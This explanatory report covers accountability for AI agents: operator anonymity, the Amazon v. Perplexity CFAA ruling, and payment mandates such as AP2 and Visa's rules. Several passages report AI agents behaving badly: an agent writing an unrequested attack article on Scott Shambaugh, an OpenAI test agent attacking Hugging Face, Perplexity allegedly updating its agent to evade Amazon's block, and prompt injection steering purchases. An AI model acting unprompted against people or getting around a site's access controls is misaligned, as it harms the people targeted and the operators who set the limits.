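People have good reasons to publish anonymously, and some will use agents to do it. Several Hacker News commenters defended the operator's anonymity because they expected the operator to receive death threats if named. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

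Pseudonymous credentials would address much of this concern. An identity service would verify the operator's identity and issue a credential under a pseudonym, perhaps a different one for each website. It would reveal the name only on a lawful request, such as a court order. A cryptographic tool called a group signature is suited to this, because it lets a website check that some registered operator signed a request but lets only a designated party identify which one. With such a credential, Shambaugh could have gone to court without the operator's name becoming public first.

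How well this protects anyone depends on the law and on whoever can open the credentials. A government that prosecutes its critics can also make lawful requests to open them. Dividing the power to open a credential between two organisations would guard against a leak or a corrupt employee, but not against a bad law. Chocron and colleagues' method exposes less, since nobody has to register in advance and agents do not constantly identify themselves. However, the model supplier still has to keep logs of what its customers' agents read and write.

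### Small operators

Signed requests could also favour large firms. The easiest policy for a website is to accept agents from a few well-known companies and block the rest, which would shut out a student running OpenClaw at home. Card networks' schemes for recognising shopping agents raise a similar concern.

Signing takes little effort, and anyone can publish a key. A site could let unknown agents read pages and report bugs, and ask for a verified operator only before they make payments or message strangers. This would fit Chan and colleagues' view of where identifiers matter most.

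Registration schemes that require money are harder to defend, because insurance that a bank could easily afford might be too expensive for a hobbyist. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of an article about agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. The article tests five liability doctrines on these agents and finds that each fails because there is nobody to hold responsible. It proposes rules modelled on those for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, including registration, proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend agents. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would offer limited liability as an incentive to register, which might make the cost worthwhile for some small operators.

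### Operators who refuse

Operators can ignore identification schemes, and websites cannot easily make identification compulsory. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a service that deals only with agents can require identifiers, but this may be harder for a service that also deals with other software. MJ Rathbun used GitHub's command-line tool, which people also use. To block unidentified agents, GitHub would have had to detect them or require credentials from everyone.

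The objection is weaker for careless operators, who may cause much of the harm. If OpenClaw attached an identifier by default, many people would probably never turn it off. The operator of MJ Rathbun might have turned it off, since they took some trouble to keep the agent's accounts separate from their own. Even then, the model suppliers' logs would have offered another way to find the operator's account. If an operator uses a self-hosted model and an account under a false name, the injured person has to rely on platform records and court orders, as with any anonymous attacker.

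## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is an agent's act?

Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. Unlike Scott Shambaugh, who did not know who operated the agent that attacked him, Amazon knew which company made the agent, but it still had to persuade a court that Perplexity was the one acting. The agent, called the Assistant, is a feature of Perplexity's web browser Comet that can find and buy products on Amazon for a customer. In August 2026 a US appeals court concluded that, under the main federal law against hacking, the customer is probably the one who enters Amazon's computers.

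### The complaint and the injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California on 4 November 2025. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows criminal prosecutions and civil claims over unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar California law. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string (text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

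PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Amazon then complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. It argued that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025).

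Perplexity called the legal threat bullying. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it said that Comet stores customers' login details only on their own devices, and that Amazon was more interested in showing customers ads. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Customers who shop through an agent see fewer of Amazon's ads, and Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites.

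On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put it on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal.

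### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy toilet paper. In the Ninth Circuit's description, as Ropes & Gray summarise it, the work passes between the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the customer's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Software on those servers analyses the screenshot and returns an instruction, such as which link to follow.
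3. The Assistant follows the instruction in the customer's browser.
4. The browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers directly. To work, the Assistant needs both a request from the customer and instructions from Perplexity.

### Why the panel chose the user

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The panel held that "whoever" means a person, so the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and cannot itself break this law. But the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies, so the panel still had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon.

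The Ninth Circuit panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court treated "access" as the act of entering a computer system. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the panel's reasoning at length. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but the panel held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the customer enters them with the Assistant's help.

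Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without making Apple the shopper. The comparison understates what the Assistant does, because working out how to complete a purchase involves far more choice than filling in an address. But the panel was asking who accessed the computer, and the two products are alike in that respect.

The CFAA creates crimes, which gave the panel another reason to read it narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, prosecutors might have accused its customers of conspiracy or of aiding the offence, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this. The panel reached the same result under the California law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*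 (2026) quotes the panel's finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### Amazon's best argument

Amazon's strongest support was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power offered people a single dashboard for their social media accounts, and Facebook users gave it permission to use theirs. Facebook told Power to stop, and Power carried on. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

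Comet's position looks much like the one in *Power Ventures*, and Judge Chesney relied on that case for this reason. Comet's customers consented to the access, Amazon refused it, and Perplexity continued. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity is hard to describe as a bystander, because its servers supply the instructions for each stage of the purchase.

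The panel answered that *Power Ventures* had concerned authorisation. The court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. The panel found *Meta v. BrandTotal* more helpful, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer.

| Case | What the developer's system did | Who accessed the website? |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The court assumed that Power did |
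| *BrandTotal* | Collected data already on the user's computer | Not the extension's developer |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Sent instructions to the user's browser | The user, on the evidence so far |

The Assistant is more active than BrandTotal's extension, but the panel treated the lack of direct contact between the developer's servers and the website as decisive. This treats the precedent fairly, since a court that assumes a point has not decided it. But the outcome then depends heavily on which computer sends the request, which most customers would never notice.

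On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact, and that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". The court refused the request on 10 September.

### Supporters and critics

In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged the panel to reverse the injunction. The browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined the brief. EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically right because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Techdirt expects the ruling to help price-comparison services, accessibility tools and researchers who audit platforms. All of them may need to use a website in ways its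 owner dislikes.

Some commentators who like the result still doubt the test. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the location of the software is a poor basis for deciding who accesses a website, since agents are moving from users' computers to providers' servers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises a related problem in comments on McCarthy's (2026) *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He says a provider that helps its users enough will become the actor, but nobody knows how much help is enough. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

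How Perplexity responded to Amazon's block is also uncertain. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* points out that the panel noted the dispute over the user-agent string in a footnote but did not resolve it. A general tool that happens to work on Amazon is easier to treat as the user's instrument than one whose maker redesigned it to defeat Amazon's block. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity redesigned its tool for that purpose, it will have a stronger case against Perplexity as an actor.

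### If the agent ran on the company's servers

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It judged only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and it interpreted only the word "access". It did not decide whether anyone's access was authorised, or whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself accesses a website.

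Many agents already work differently from Comet's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer, so a shop receives requests from the provider's system, not the customer's browser. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might then find that the provider is the one accessing the shop. If so, the provider would have to show that its access was authorised, and *Power Ventures* would again favour a shop that had told the provider to stop.

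Wu would avoid this result by asking for whom the agent was acting. An agent that carries out a user's request would presumptively have the user's permission to enter, wherever its software runs. The provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. Wu also argues that Amazon's barrier did not withdraw anyone's authorisation, because customers' logins still worked and Amazon objected only to their choice of software.

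Perplexity's earlier shopping tool, "Buy with Pro", would be harder to defend on either test. Amazon alleges in its complaint, according to Retail Insight Network, that the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If so, the customer still wanted the goods, but Perplexity held the account, so it could not have relied on a customer's login.

### If the agent acted unprompted

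The panel could connect each purchase to a customer who asked for it. That connection weakens as an agent takes more steps that nobody requested. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for instance, told it to write a blog but denied asking for the article about Shambaugh. If an agent like that broke into a website on its own, it would be hard to say that the operator "intentionally" accessed the site, as the CFAA requires. At the appeal hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

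Techdirt discusses this problem using the case of the OpenAI test agent that attacked Hugging Face. Most commentators doubt that OpenAI broke the CFAA, partly because no person decided to break in. Techdirt thinks a company could still be liable for how it configured such a test.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a white paper from Stanford's legal informatics centre, CodeX, argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). Wu's test would close the gap in a way that may be hard on users. Suppose the Assistant misreads a page and enters part of a website that the customer never meant it to visit. The error serves neither the customer nor Perplexity. Under Wu's presumption, the court would judge the entry as if the customer had made it, unless the website's operator could connect it to one of Perplexity's purposes.

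### A user who cannot inspect the agent

The panel's own ruling creates the same difficulty. Techdirt observes that the ruling shifts liability without removing it, and that a company determined to keep agents off its website now knows to pursue the agents' users. The panel doubted that Congress wanted to make those users criminals, but that would not stop a company from threatening them with a civil claim. Many people would probably give in to a lawyer's letter, even if the claim was weak.

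A Comet customer chooses the task and can stop using the browser, but doesn't write the instructions that Perplexity's servers send back or decide what goes into an update. If Amazon's account of August 2025 is correct, customers who installed Perplexity's update got past a barrier they may not have known existed. It may be sensible to read the CFAA as treating customers as the people who accessed Amazon, but that would be a poor reason to hold them responsible for the evasion.

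Closer supervision by users would not solve this. Kolt (2026), applying the law and economics of agency to AI, warns that monitoring may fail when agents make decisions at great speed and scale that people cannot interpret. Regulators usually say that deployers must answer for their agents, but this doesn't clearly help either, because a private customer who uses the Assistant is its deployer. The customer may also have no record of what Perplexity's software did with the screenshots.

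The panel expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Such claims may be more useful than the CFAA to an injured customer or website, because a court could consider what Perplexity designed and knew as well as whose computer sent the request.

Amazon also has trouble inspecting the agent, because it can examine the requests that reach its own servers but not everything that happens inside Perplexity's system. On 21 September 2026, back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the judges something its own servers contradicted. If the allegation concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the fact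 the panel's ruling depended on.

### What websites can still do

The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's amended complaint relies on contract law, and Ropes & Gray list two other possible claims, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (here, wrongful interference with Amazon's servers). Wu adds copyright infringement, misappropriation and unjust enrichment for cases where a provider takes a website's content or data.

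Such claims can succeed after a CFAA claim has failed. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access "without authorization". The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they use the store, so a contract claim would be easiest to bring against them. To win one against Perplexity, Amazon would presumably have to show that the company had accepted the conditions itself or was legally responsible for its customers' breach. The accounts behind "Buy with Pro" might help show that Perplexity accepted the conditions, but they would not establish that the Assistant's later purchases broke the same agreement.

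Amazon can also close the accounts of customers who send agents in breach of its terms. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest it had done this to anyone using the Assistant, perhaps because punishing paying customers would be unpopular. A less drastic option is to block the agent. Amazon began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, on 20 September 2026, the day before the amended complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to.

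Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Customers, whose details were at stake, had no obvious way to check which company was right. If Muse had identified itself with signed requests, Amazon could have enforced its rules without first having to detect the agent, but it could also have shut out a competitor more easily.

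Goldman sees problems with giving websites either too little or too much control. Operators need to be able to keep out hostile software, but they tend to claim more control than they need. If courts enforce every restriction in a website's terms, people could face serious liability for using an ordinary tool without checking whether each site allowed it.

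## Payment mandates: proving what a buyer authorised

When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank asks whether the customer authorised it. The answer is usually clear for an ordinary online order, because a person chose the goods, saw the price and pressed "buy". But a customer who tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120 within a week has authorised only a goal. The agent chooses the shoes, the shop and the time of payment, and the customer may not see what it bought until the parcel arrives.

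No law in force in the US, EU or UK settles whether such a customer has authorised the particular purchase or only the shopping, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants with disputed payments. The payment industry's main response is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase. Google announced one design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

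### One pair of shoes under AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection cannot be prevented, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the one that runs the buyer's own agent. Ordinary software outside the agent therefore has to check what the agent does.

The protocol uses two mandates. The checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money, covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping by agents, describes the first as what "protects business" and the second as what "protects funds" (UCP). Each mandate can be *open*, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, meaning it approves one specific order.

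The shoe purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the buyer's request into a list of limits. It sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, such as a wallet app.
2. The buyer reads the limits and confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
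3. Three days later the agent finds an acceptable pair for $112. The shop sends it a signed checkout with the item, the price and the terms.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, which ties it to that order.
5. The credential provider, for instance a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one and releases a payment token.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and both checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the order is the one it signed and that it falls within the buyer's limits.
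7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then each return a signed receipt.

| Buyer's request | Limit in the open mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | One item from a list of product numbers, from a listed shop | The shop |
| At most $120 | A payment of no more than 12,000 cents, to a listed shop | The credential provider and the payment processor |
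| Within a week | A latest payment date and an expiry time | The credential provider and the payment processor |

AP2 cannot limit a purchase to "running shoes" because its standard limits identify products by number. The agent has to decide which products count as running shoes and put them on the list. If the request does not name a specific product, the shop can require the buyer to come back and confirm the order.

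The bank that issued the card still decides whether to approve the payment. It may receive the payment mandate and a signal that an agent was involved, and it may ask the buyer for confirmation. But the product list goes to the shop, so the bank could approve the payment without knowing what the buyer had asked for. The same division keeps the buyer's $120 cap out of the checkout mandate, which is sensible because a shop that knew the cap might raise its price to meet it.

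### What each party can prove

If the buyer disputes the purchase, a card network can combine the two mandates and the two receipts. The shop can use them to prove that the agent had permission to buy that pair of shoes there. The buyer can prove that there was a cap, and the credential provider can prove that $112 was within it.

In practice the buyer is in the weakest position. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, lists the shopping agent and the shop as the parties that may supply the checkout mandate. It does not specify how long they must keep it, how anyone else can obtain it or how a network should decide a dispute. A buyer in a dispute with the agent's provider might have to ask the shop for evidence against the provider. The bank has a similar problem, because the protocol does not yet include an automated way to retrieve a checkout mandate.

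The evidence also depends on whose key signed the open mandates. AP2 allows the buyer to sign with a credential from an independent issuer that the shop and the payment companies trust, or the agent's provider to sign with its own key after obtaining the buyer's consent. The second option is simpler to set up, but the proof that the buyer agreed to the limits is then a statement by the company whose agent may have made the mistake. If the buyer says that the screen showed a different limit, the provider's signature cannot establish whether that is true.

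The sample agents published with AP2 show how the messages fit together. Because they use mock payment services, they don't show how a card network would rule on a disputed purchase.

### A $135 charge, the wrong size and a poor choice

| What went wrong | Would AP2's checks stop it? | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $135 under a $120 cap | Yes | The payment exceeded the cap |
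| The agent wrote a cap of $150, the buyer approved it, and the shoes cost $135 | No | The buyer authorised up to $150 |
| The agent orders a size that is not on the list | Yes | The order did not match the list |
| The agent listed the wrong size and the buyer approved it | No | The buyer authorised that size |
| The shop sends a different size from the one ordered | No | What the shop agreed to send, but not what arrived |
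| The agent pays $118 for shoes that another listed shop sells for $80 | No | A valid purchase |

A payment of $135 under a $120 cap is the easiest case. The credential provider should refuse to release a token and return a signed error. If it releases one anyway, the mandate is good evidence that the provider failed to do its job. The cap applies to the whole payment, so $120 shoes with $15 delivery would fail even if the buyer meant the $120 to cover only the shoes.

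AP2's documentation defines the cap in a mandate as a whole number of cents, and one example gives a $200 cap as 20000. But another example gives a cap as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that followed the second example could read the shoe buyer's $120 cap, written as 12000, as $12,000. Companies will presumably catch an error this large in testing, but it shows that a precise rule can still fail when two programs read it differently.

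The agent's misreadings are more likely to go undetected, because the agent drafts the limits and the buyer then signs them as their own. Suppose the buyer wears a women's 9 and the agent lists the product number for an 8. A careful buyer would notice if the screen showed the size clearly, but a hurried one would approve it, and the order would then pass every later check. The mandate would protect the shop, which had sent what was ordered, and leave the buyer worse off than having no record.

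If the shop sends the wrong item, the signed checkout shows what the shop promised to send. The buyer still needs a photograph or a returned parcel to prove what arrived, as in any other mail-order dispute.

AP2 does not claim to prevent poor choices. According to its documentation, an attacker's text could steer an agent towards a bad product, but the limits bound the damage. In the shoe case, the buyer cannot lose more than $120. That protects against theft but does little for someone who receives an overpriced pair every few months. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a more expensive example, in which an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. As Wagman points out,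 a signature cannot prove that the agent interpreted the buyer's preferences correctly or was free of outside incentives.

Some of these preferences could become limits. "Nothing nonrefundable without asking me" is precise enough for software to check, and AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit. Others, such as "comfortable for long runs", would still depend on the agent's judgement.

#### A second pair

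The agent might also buy two pairs for $112 each. Both payments are under $120, but the buyer wanted only one pair. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a single-purchase mandate unless it holds a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The agent's own software is mainly responsible for enforcing this rule. The specification allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject the second payment but does not require them to. This seems strange for a protocol that treats the agent as a potential attacker. Requiring the credential provider to check would be safer, since it sees the payment mandate each time the agent asks for a token.

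### How the other schemes compare

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, complements AP2 more than it competes with it. *Verifiable Intent*, a draft at version 0.1, describes a chain of signed credentials that provides evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a person gave it. If the buyer is present, the chain confirms that they approved the basket. If the agent is working alone, the chain gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. The $118 shoes would also pass under this scheme because they are within scope.

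Visa presents its Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for merchants to recognise trusted agents and verify their credentials. Each signature works once, for one merchant and for a limited time. The shoe shop could use it to distinguish the buyer's agent from a malicious bot, much as a website can use the signed requests that might have helped Scott Shambaugh. But the shop could not learn from the signature alone what the buyer had asked for.

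OpenAI has mostly kept buyers involved in payments. It maintains the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payment company Stripe. The protocol gives merchants a payment token instead of the card number, and it powered Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. OpenAI shelved Instant Checkout earlier in 2026, then launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use the wallet, and they approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID.

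A buyer who has to approve the final order can notice a $135 total or the wrong size before paying. Wagman objects that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", and expects the safeguard to disappear. OpenAI does plan to allow spending limits and pre-approved purchases, but has given no date. An extra tap seems a minor inconvenience when buying shoes, but Wagman's objection is stronger for purchases that depend on speed, such as concert tickets that sell out in minutes.

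Card companies are also working on the gap between the shop's records and the bank's. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

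### Visa's rules for agent platforms

Signed evidence is useful in a dispute only if some rule gives it weight. The 24 October 2026 edition of the Visa Core Rules includes a section on the duties of companies that run payment agents. Earlier editions had the section under a different number, and *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April.

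As Chargeflow summarises the section, an agent platform must verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. The platform must keep a confirmation of each order available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a platform.

The section also makes cardholders responsible for any actions of the agent platform. If a platform ignored a $120 cap and made the $135 charge, it would have broken its duty to use only the cardholder's criteria, and Visa could punish it. But the cardholder would still be responsible for what the platform did, and these rules would give them no redress for the money they lost.

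The cardholder can still use Visa's ordinary dispute process, and a card network's rules cannot remove rights under federal law. But TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, notes that neither Visa nor Mastercard publishes a dispute code specific to agents. It also says the 120-day confirmation preserves what Visa's system processed but not the reasoning behind it. The buyer of the $118 shoes would need that reasoning to show that the agent had ignored a better offer.

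### Who bears the loss in the United States

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments, but they define "unauthorised" in ways that may exclude most mistakes made by agents.

#### Debit cards and the word "person"

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A consumer who reports such a transfer within two business days loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report. If the consumer does not report within 60 days of the bank statement, there is no limit on losses from transfers made after those 60 days.

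Under Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, a code or another means of access to the account. The official commentary, in Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family member. If a man lends his sister a debit card to spend $120 and she spends $135, he bears the whole loss.

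Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is like the sister. The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organisation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Software is neither, and AI has no legal personhood in the US (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). At first this seems to help the buyer, since the exception applies only to a person.

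It may not help much, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, a court could find that the buyer initiated the $135 payment, just as the Ninth Circuit found that the customer probably enters Amazon's computers when using Perplexity's Assistant. The payment would then not count as unauthorised, and the buyer would bear the loss. If the court instead found that the company behind the agent initiated the payment, the company would count as a person because it is an organisation. The exception would then apply if the buyer had given the company the card details, and the buyer would again bear the loss.

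Payment tokens might let a buyer avoid the exception. The buyer could argue that a token limited to one purchase of up to $120, which only the agent can use, is not an access device, and that the company never received one. The company would then have acted without authority and without the access device that triggers the exception. Even if a court accepted this argument, a buyer who kept the shoes would probably have received a benefit.

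According to Mondaq's legal analysis *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent credentials to make payments, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on the question.

#### Credit cards

Regulation Z sets a broader test for authority but gives the buyer more ways to complain. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the agent could act for the cardholder. A shop that received a valid-looking order from the buyer's usual agent would have a good argument that the agent had apparent authority, even if it had gone beyond its instructions. If the payment was unauthorised, the cardholder loses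 no more than $50.

However, as Mondaq notes, a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must give notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and the issuer then has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute. The right to dispute would help a buyer if the shop sent the wrong size, but it is less clear that it would help if the agent ordered the wrong size, because the shop would have delivered what was ordered.

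These differences complicate consumer advice. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* suggests giving an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. That caps the total loss, but payments from the account fall under Regulation E, which gives the buyer a weaker case. The article also names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. For a buyer who has a choice, a credit card with a low limit looks safer than a debit card.

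### The position in the United Kingdom

UK law also relies on consent: under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment provider. The payer can let someone else start the payment, so it matters little whether an agent is a person. A UK court would probably focus on whether the consent covered the particular purchase. Payment providers usually bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For a $135 debit payment that exceeds a $120 limit, a UK buyer therefore seems to have a better argument than an American one, provided the bank had agreed to accept consent in the form of a limit.

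Payment providers must also authenticate the payer, usually by two independent means, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, this requirement, called strong customer authentication, normally includes *dynamic linking*, which ties the authentication to a particular amount and payee. Dynamic linking suits a buyer who approves a finished order but fits an open mandate badly, because when the shoe buyer signs, nobody knows which shop the agent will choose or whether the price will be $112 or $118.

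Visa reports that all transactions in its UK "Agentic Ready" programme used its payment passkeys, which link each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. It says this supports compliance with the authentication rules. A passkey can prove that the buyer gave the instruction, but the rules determine whether an instruction given on Monday is enough for a payment whose details the agent decides on Thursday.

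The UK Treasury has asked whether those rules need to change. Its consultation, published on 14 July 2026, covered consent, authentication and liability for agents' payments. It closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not responded by mid-November.

### Who should pay

Banks have warned about the risk to consumers but have not offered to bear it. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large US retail banks, warns in a white paper that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that these "could be costly". Its chief executive, Lindsey Johnson, wants consumer protections to develop alongside the technology, "not years after problems emerge" (Consumer Bankers Association). Banks have a stake in these protections because they would have to reimburse customers if the law treated agents' mistakes as unauthorised payments.

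Merchants want proof that they filled the order they received. Chargeflow advises them to keep a signed record of consent for every agent order and to cite Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility if a customer says the agent acted alone. This defence is fair if the shop sent exactly what a valid mandate described, but less convincing if the shop's own software persuaded the agent to accept worse terms. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, says that how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms should divide losses is largely unresolved for anything beyond straightforward fraud.

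Agent platforms have so far left most losses with others. According to Wagman, OpenAI's wallet terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the usual card protections. AP2, whose developer also builds shopping agents, supplies evidence for disputes but leaves the card networks to decide who is liable.

In March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to correct errors. It did so partly to speed up the adoption of agents, which suggests that stronger protection need not be bad for the industry. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

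Wagman proposes that the loss fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry set a precedent when it introduced chip cards. It moved the cost of certain counterfeit fraud to whichever party had not adopted the chip, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

The principle gives plausible answers for the shoe purchase. A credential provider that released $135 under a $120 cap should pay, because it could have prevented the loss by comparing the two amounts. If the agent misread the buyer's size, the agent's provider should pay, because it could have designed a clearer approval screen or made the agent ask. If the buyer gave the wrong size and then approved it, the buyer should bear the loss. Visa's rule initially assigns all three losses to the buyer, which gives agent platforms little financial reason to improve.

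The principle is harder to apply to the overpriced pair. The agent may have missed the cheaper offer, or its provider may have earned a commission from the more expensive shop. Only the provider is likely to know which, and no mandate requires it to disclose this. A rule could require the provider to either show how the agent chose or refund the difference. The provider would then have to keep records of the offers the agent considered, and the rule would raise the cost of cheap purchases for everyone.

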